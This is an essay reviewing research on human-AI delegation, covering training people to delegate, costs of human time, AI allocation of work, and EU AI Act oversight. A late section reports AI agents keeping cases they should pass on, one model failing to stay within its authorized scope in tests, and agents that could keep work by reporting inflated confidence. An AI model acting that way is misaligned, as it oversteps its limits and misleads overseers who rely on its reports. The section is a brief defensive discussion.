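In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, people's existing knowledge of AI had no reliable effect on how often they delegated, while those with more general trust in automation delegated more often. This is consistent with the training result, because people can choose better items to delegate without delegating more often. The finding suggests that employers shouldn't use knowledge of AI as a substitute for testing how well someone delegates.

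### Teaching rules about where an AI fails

In Cologne, Fügener and colleagues taught people to delegate whenever they felt less than certain, a rule that depended on people's weak self-knowledge. A rule about the items themselves, such as "use the AI for photographs taken at night", avoids this problem.

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, helped people work out such rules from examples. Their participants answered questions about written passages with an AI's advice. The training had four steps:

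1. The participant answers a chosen question with the AI's help.
2. She learns whether she and the AI were right.
3. She sees what similar questions have in common.
4. She writes down when to trust the AI on questions like these.

To choose the examples, the researchers assumed that people treat a new question like the most similar ones they remember. They then used a computer to search for the examples that would prevent the most mistakes if people learned this way.

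About half of the people who received the training correctly identified where the AI failed, and they did better afterwards. But they may have been more able or attentive to begin with, so comparing them with the others may overstate the effect of the training.

If half of the learners miss the pattern, the obvious remedy is to tell them what it is. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed software that finds and describes such patterns automatically. It uses records of what people answered alone and when they relied on the AI to search for groups of similar items where people rely on the AI too little or too much.

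A language model describes each group in words, and the software improves the description by looking for counterexamples. For instance, the model first described one group of photographs as "the highway during the night" in various kinds of weather. The software found a busy city street at night that was outside the group, and the next description specified a highway without much traffic. People learn each rule by trying an example, seeing whether they and the AI were right, and then reading the description and the recommendation.

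The researchers tested this training by having people spot traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars. It raised the accuracy of people working with the AI by 5.2%. The training had no effect when people answered multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects with GPT-3.5. Showing people the recommendations without the training made them do worse.

Participants in both tests saw the AI's answer before giving their own, so these results are about advice rather than delegation. Some of what they learned would be useless to a delegator. A summary of the AI's performance listed its accuracy as 90% on photographs with more than five traffic lights, 62% on those with one to four, and 86% on those with none. The AI's task was to detect whether a photograph contained any traffic lights, so a delegator would have to do the task themselves before they could use these figures.

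Other features in the summary were easier to see but less useful for predicting the AI's mistakes. The AI was right on 75% of photographs taken in daylight or overcast weather and 83% of those without cars, compared with 78% overall. Simple rules can't help a delegator much if the features she can see are so weakly related to the AI's mistakes.

### Help with delegating a whole job

When people give an AI a whole job, they also have to explain what they want. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* tested an interface meant to help with this. 
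The study had 297 American workers each write two business briefs with GPT-5.3. For the first brief, about half used the interface, which asked about the purpose, reader and scope, and then offered ways to divide the work. The others used an ordinary chat window.

The extra questions improved the first brief by 0.29 standard deviations, a small effect, but people took 28 minutes instead of 16. Nobody had the questions for the second brief, but people who had used them on the first still wrote slightly better briefs (0.21 standard deviations) in about the same time as the others. They also seem to have given the AI clearer instructions.

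Participants who had the extra questions rated the AI as less helpful and the work as more demanding, although their briefs were better. A company that chose its tools by user satisfaction might therefore reject this one. Another language model scored the briefs, and the researchers checked its scores against people's ratings of a sample.

This experiment tested how well people instruct an AI, which is different from knowing which work to give it. All the participants used the AI for both briefs and never had to decide whether they could have written one better alone.

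### Why feedback did not help in Cologne

Fügener and colleagues found that telling people the right answer after each photograph did not improve their delegation. Many of those participants were careless, but carelessness may not fully explain the result, because Cau and Spano also found that feedback did not improve people's judgment of their own answers.

Feedback on one photograph may be hard to apply to the next. Someone who finds out that she confused two dog breeds learns little about whether she will recognize a bird. Apartments are easier to group because each has a location, a size and an age. A real estate agent who starts to doubt her price estimates for Munich can apply that doubt to every apartment there.

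People can also compare their thinking with a chart more easily when they can put it into words. A real estate agent can say how much an extra room should add to the price, but most people can't say how they recognize a husky. The method that worked for apartments and loans may therefore not work for photographs.

Feedback also reveals the AI's mistakes. *Knowing (Not) to Know* cites earlier research in which people became reluctant to use an algorithm after seeing it make an error. In the experiment by Taudien and colleagues, people who saw only whether the AI had been right delegated less than people who got no feedback. The real estate agents never saw the AI fail while they were delegating, so they might have become less willing to use it in a job where they saw its mistakes.

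Comparing the professionals with the Cologne participants can't show whether feedback or explanations work better, because the two groups differed in too many other ways. To find out, researchers would have to test both methods on the same task with equally attentive people.

### Whether the gains last

The experiments with professionals measured delegation shortly after the explanation. The real estate agents took about 12 minutes to finish the study, and the people judging loans took about 47. An employer would want to know whether the effect lasts through weeks of ordinary work, in which people forget the charts and learn from results.

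The writing experiment provides some evidence that a benefit can continue after the help ends, but the second brief came in the same session as the first. Three days later, the researchers asked participants only what they had written about and did not test whether they still gave better instructions.

Delegation itself could also weaken people's knowledge of their own ability. An agent who lets an AI price every apartment in Munich stops practising and no longer finds out how well she would have done, so she may not notice if she later gets better or worse at it. Occasionally pricing a few herself and comparing the results with the AI's would help, much as an AI that divides the work can send people some items just to check how well they do.

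### When a new model arrives

What a person learns about her own abilities should stay useful when her employer replaces the AI. Suppose a real estate agent gets 30% of Munich apartment prices and 70% of other prices right, and an AI gets 60% of both right. If half of the apartments are in Munich and she delegates only those, the combined score is 65%. If a new AI gets 80% of both right and she delegates the same apartments, the score rises to 75%. She would score 80% by delegating everything, but she is still right to delegate the Munich apartments.

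Knowledge about an AI can become harmful when the AI changes. Suppose a person classifies cases, half of them from Munich, and gets 70% right everywhere. The AI gets 90% right in Munich and 50% elsewhere, so she learns to delegate only the Munich cases and scores 80%. A new AI then replaces it that is better on average, but gets 60% right in Munich and 95% elsewhere. If she keeps delegating only the Munich cases, her score falls to 65%, below the 70% she would get working alone.

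Mozannar and colleagues recognized in 2021 that people's understanding of an AI has to change whenever the AI does. The software from 2023 could speed this up by comparing the new AI's answers with those people had already given on their own, then writing new rules. People would still have to unlearn the old rules, which hurt the performance of workers in Bansal and colleagues' study.

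## Whether better accuracy is reason enough to let the AI decide

People are slow to learn to delegate, and some of what they learn goes out of date when the AI changes. An employer could avoid this problem by letting the AI divide the work, as in the Cologne simulation, where accuracy reached 87.0%. But accuracy measures only how many answers are right, not how much human work went into them or what that work is like for the people who do it.

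### The cost of human time

Suppose an AI reads 100 invoices and gets 80 right. It could pass the 40 with its lowest confidence scores to a clerk. The AI would get 20 of these right and the clerk 24, so the combined score would rise to 84. The clerk costs €30 an hour and takes three minutes per invoice, or €1.50 each. Every mistake costs the company €10.

The four extra right answers save €40, but the clerk's time costs €60. The company therefore loses €20 by dividing the work more accurately.

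The AI would do better with a stricter rule. It should pass on an invoice only if the clerk's chance of being right is more than 15 percentage points higher than its own, because €1.50 is 15% of €10. Suppose that on the ten hardest invoices the AI would get three right and the clerk six, a difference of 30 points. On the other 30, the AI would get 17 right and the clerk 18, a difference of about three points. The AI should then pass on only the ten hardest.

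| Arrangement | Right answers | Clerk's time | Cost of mistakes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80 | €0 | €200 | €200 |
| AI passes on 40 invoices | 84 | €60 | €160 | €220 |
| AI passes on the ten hardest | 83 | €15 | €170 | €185 |
| Clerk alone | 70 | €150 | €300 | €450 |

Supporters of AI-to-human delegation can reply that this affects only where to set the threshold. A designer can build the 15 points into the rule, and the AI will apply that rule to every invoice. If the clerk divided the work herself, she would have to look at all 100 invoices. At half a minute each, that would cost €25 before she had processed any.

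The rule requires someone to estimate what a mistake costs. If each mistake cost €100, the required difference would be only 1.5 points, and the AI should pass on all 40 invoices. A company can estimate the cost of a mistake on an invoice, but a hospital would find it much harder to put a price on a missed cancer.

### People who receive their work from an AI

The Cologne simulation assumed that people would classify photographs just as well if an AI had chosen which ones to give them. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues tested this in *Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) with 196 people recruited online. Each person sorted 20 distorted photographs into 16 classes, such as airplanes and bears.

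The AI passed a photograph on to a person if it estimated that a person was more likely to be right than it was. One group received photographs that they knew the AI had passed on. A second group received photographs from the same selection but didn't know an AI had chosen them. The third group received a random sample of all the photographs.

| Group | Accuracy | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Self-efficacy (1 to 7) |
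|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the AI had chosen | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Did not know | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| Random photographs | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that she can do a task well. Both groups with the AI's selection scored significantly higher than the third group on all three measures. Knowing that an AI had chosen the work made no significant difference to their scores, which supports the assumption behind the simulation, at least for a session of about ten minutes.

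The AI would have correctly classified only 60% of the photographs it passed to people. When people classified them instead, the combined accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone. These figures imply that the AI passed on about 17% of the photographs, so people had to classify about four for each additional right answer. That takes at most two minutes, which would be little time to spend on getting an X-ray right but a lot for a picture of a bear.

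Hemmer and colleagues attribute the gains in accuracy and satisfaction to greater self-efficacy. But participants rated their self-efficacy after classifying photographs that the AI had predicted people would get right, so they may have felt more capable simply because the photographs were easier. One of the three satisfaction questions also asked how satisfied people were with their own performance. The experiment is good evidence that people like work that suits them, but weaker evidence that they benefit from having an AI manager.

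*Towards Understanding AI Delegation* (Westphal, Hemmer and colleagues, 2024), which seems to be a further analysis of the same experiment, found that receiving work from the AI can protect people with low visual processing ability from doing worse and being less satisfied. The 2023 paper measured this ability by asking people to rate how easily they interpret images or rotate objects in their minds, compared with others of their age, so the people who benefited may have been those who thought they were bad at such tasks. The AI had learned from the pooled answers of many people, so it did not adapt its choices to individual weaknesses.

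### A stream of hard cases

A threshold on the AI's confidence instead gives people the work that is hard for the AI, and in Cologne much of that work was hard for people too. Hemmer and colleagues' participants received easier photographs than usual, but people working under such a threshold would receive harder ones, which might lower their satisfaction and self-efficacy.

A person who sees only hard cases might stay more attentive than she would through a long series of easy ones, or she might tire sooner. Even a moderate loss of accuracy could cancel the benefit of giving her the hard cases. Suppose an AI gets 72 of 80 easy cases and 13 of 20 hard ones right, a score of 85. If she gets 70% of the hard cases right, passing them to her raises the score to 86. If seeing only hard cases lowers her accuracy to 60%, the score is 84, which is worse than the AI alone. Mou and colleagues found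 that some people's accuracy fell by more than ten points within one session, so a fall of this size is possible.

People's skills could also improve or decline. A radiologist who reads only the X-rays that an AI cannot classify confidently gets more practice with difficult cases, which may make her better at them. But she sees fewer normal X-rays to compare them with, and a trainee loses the easy cases that people usually learn from.

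We lack good evidence on these effects. The simulations with chest X-rays and breast screening used judgments from physicians who had not been reading cases selected by an AI, and ten minutes of classifying photographs can't show what happens over months. A hospital could measure the effects by randomly assigning radiologists to read either AI-selected or unselected cases for six months, then giving them all the same test.

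Designers who worry about fatigue and skill can have the AI add some easy cases to each person's work, although this takes up people's time without improving accuracy much.

### Giving up accuracy for more enjoyable work

Even workers who stay accurate may dislike the tasks they are left with. Hemmer and colleagues expect that people who find a task meaningful will resent losing it to an AI, while people who find it tedious may be glad to give it up. They also cite a study in which some Uber drivers had negative feelings about working for an algorithm.

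In 1973, when companies were introducing computers, the economist Herbert Simon raised the question of whether an employer should accept worse results to make work more enjoyable. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, measured how people answer it. They asked 200 participants to act as managers and assign projects to a human worker or an AI. For each project, participants saw how accurate the worker and the AI would be and how much more or less the worker would enjoy it than her other work, with a maximum score of 100.

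On average, participants treated about 3.5 points of the worker's enjoyment as equal to one point of accuracy. If the AI was ten points more accurate, they would typically still choose the human worker if her enjoyment of the project exceeded about 35 points. They gave more weight to dislike than to enjoyment, and would give up one point of accuracy to spare her three points of dislike or to give her four points of enjoyment.

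A second experiment, with 600 people, described each project as having low, medium or high stakes. Offsetting one point of accuracy took 3.0 points of enjoyment at low stakes, 4.0 at medium stakes and 6.1 at high stakes. Participants still gave enjoyment some weight when the stakes were high.

These managers faced no consequences for mistakes, and showing them a figure for enjoyment may have suggested that it should count. A real employer might care less about enjoyment. But an AI could apply such a preference as easily as it compares accuracy. At a rate of 3.5, it would give the worker a project on which she was five points less accurate than the AI if the project would add 20 points to her enjoyment.

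### The right to decide

People may also value choosing their own work, regardless of what they choose. Suppose a clerk could earn a euro a day more, with no added risk, by letting an AI select her cases, but she still selects them herself. The right to choose is then worth at least a euro a day to her. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) found that most participants valued a decision right beyond what it helped them earn. The experiment didn't involve AI, but a similar wish to choose may explain why some people in Cologne seem to have overstated their certainty to keep photographs.

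Supporters of AI-to-human delegation can treat the loss of choice as another cost. If the AI's division of the work is valuable enough, the employer can pay people more for giving up the choice, as employers do for night shifts.

When people use AI for their own purposes, they want different amounts of control for different tasks. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each participant considered nine of 45 possible jobs for an AI agent, from booking a trip to helping with emotional distress, and said how much of each job the AI should do. They wanted the AI to do the whole job in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. They were most willing to hand over travel and communication, and least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support.

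On a five-point scale, respondents trusted a human worker (3.41) or a team of a person and an AI (3.43) more than an AI alone (3.02). Their average answer on how far the AI should lead such a team was 2.65, slightly below the middle of the scale.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an AI to do much of the work while they stay involved, supervise it or keep final authority, but the evidence that people want to keep authority is weaker than this suggests. Of 2,156 written answers about how the AI should do a job, 66.2% included a request for help or collaboration, 48.0% included a request for the AI to carry out the task, and only 8.8% explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override what it did. However, people were not asked who should have the final say, and many may have assumed they would. Those who wanted no AI at all were not asked how it should do the job.

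One respondent wanted an AI to find a time for an appointment but ask before confirming it. This gives her control over the result, but she has to check every appointment, so it isn't strictly delegation. The survey asked people about running their own lives, but a worker whose employer uses an AI to select her cases has less say from the start and may feel differently.

### Human oversight in EU law

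When an AI divides the work, somebody still has to answer for the mistakes. The European Union's AI Act addresses this partly by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems, which include some AI used in medicine, lending and employment. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them during use. According to INNOQ's *Article 14*, an unofficial copy with a summary, people must be able to understand, monitor, intervene in and override the system. Another article requires organizations that use such a system to give its overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

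These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, and the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 14 does not seem to require a person to check every decision. If it did, there would be no need for its special rule on certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. According to the copy published by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

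An AI that decides only the cases where its confidence is high could satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act if people can monitor, overrule and stop it, though courts have had little chance to test this reading. The system that assigns cases to the AI or to a person might also count as high-risk, because the Act's high-risk list includes AI that allocates tasks to workers based on their individual behavior or personal traits. A system trained on one radiologist's past answers might fit this description, but one that only applies a threshold to the AI's confidence probably would not.

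Oversight is difficult when nobody sees the cases that the AI keeps. Suppose it keeps 10,000 a month and gets 1% wrong. An overseer who rechecks 200 at random will find about two mistakes. If the error rate doubled, she would find about four, but she would also find four or more by chance about one month in seven if nothing had changed. If she rechecked 1,000 cases, she would expect the mistakes to rise from ten to 20, which is much easier to notice. Good oversight therefore uses some of the human time that the AI was supposed to save.

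Requiring a person to make every decision would not necessarily be safer. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports a warning that people do not always judge an AI's decisions well, partly because they can't always see how it reached them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that requiring a person to make every decision can also lower accuracy when the AI is strong.

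It would also be unfair to blame a worker for cases she never saw. *Task delegation from AI to humans* (Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues, 2023) analyzes AI-to-human delegation with principal-agent theory, which economists use to study people who give work to others with different interests. Software can't be fired for giving cases to the wrong people, as a human manager can, so responsibility has to rest with the people who chose it and decided how it should work.

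### An AI that keeps cases it should pass on

An AI may detect that it is likely to fail and still not hand the work over, as sometimes happened in Trinh and colleagues' tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

Companies can reduce this risk by separating the AI that does the work from the software that assigns it. The Cologne classifier, for example, could not keep a photograph that fell below the threshold, whereas an agent that decides for itself when to ask for help can keep such a case. Even with separate software, an agent can keep a case by reporting high confidence if the software assigns work based on that report.

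A company can also test the allocator on cases the AI usually gets wrong, and count how many reach a person. The company should do this itself, because a supplier that charges for each case its AI completes has a reason to let the AI keep too many.

### Applying a rule and setting one

In Cologne, the AI applied a rule that people had set. Fügener and colleagues chose accuracy as the goal, gave no weight to human time, and set the threshold at people's average accuracy. The result supports letting an AI choose which items to delegate under such a rule, but it doesn't show that an AI should choose the goal or decide how much weight to give people's time.

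Accuracy alone often can't settle those questions. Designers could set Leibig and colleagues' breast-screening AI to find more cancers or to save radiologists more work, and it would apply either setting equally well. Choosing between them means deciding how many missed cancers are acceptable in return for shorter queues and fewer false alarms, and the people who run the program are accountable for that choice.

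If a language model made such choices, they would depend on which model the company used. Collins and colleagues gave their project assignments to 21 models as well as to people. When they did not specify the stakes, 13 of the models weighed enjoyment against accuracy in significantly different proportions from people. Eight of these gave enjoyment less weight than people did, and in the most extreme case one point of accuracy counted as much as about 25 points of enjoyment.

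The stakes also affected most models' choices more than they affected people's. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did, and at high stakes, 19 gave it less. Five models never chose enjoyment over accuracy when the stakes were high. If a company let a model make these trade-offs, an update to the model could change how the company treats its staff without anyone having decided on the change.

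In learning to defer, the computer learns from past records which cases to pass to a person, so the line between applying a rule and setting one is less clear. But a designer still decides how much weight to give each kind of mistake and the use of a person's time. An AI that could change those weights would be setting the rule. A company can prevent this by letting only a named manager change them and recording each change, so that a radiologist who receives too many cases knows whom to ask.
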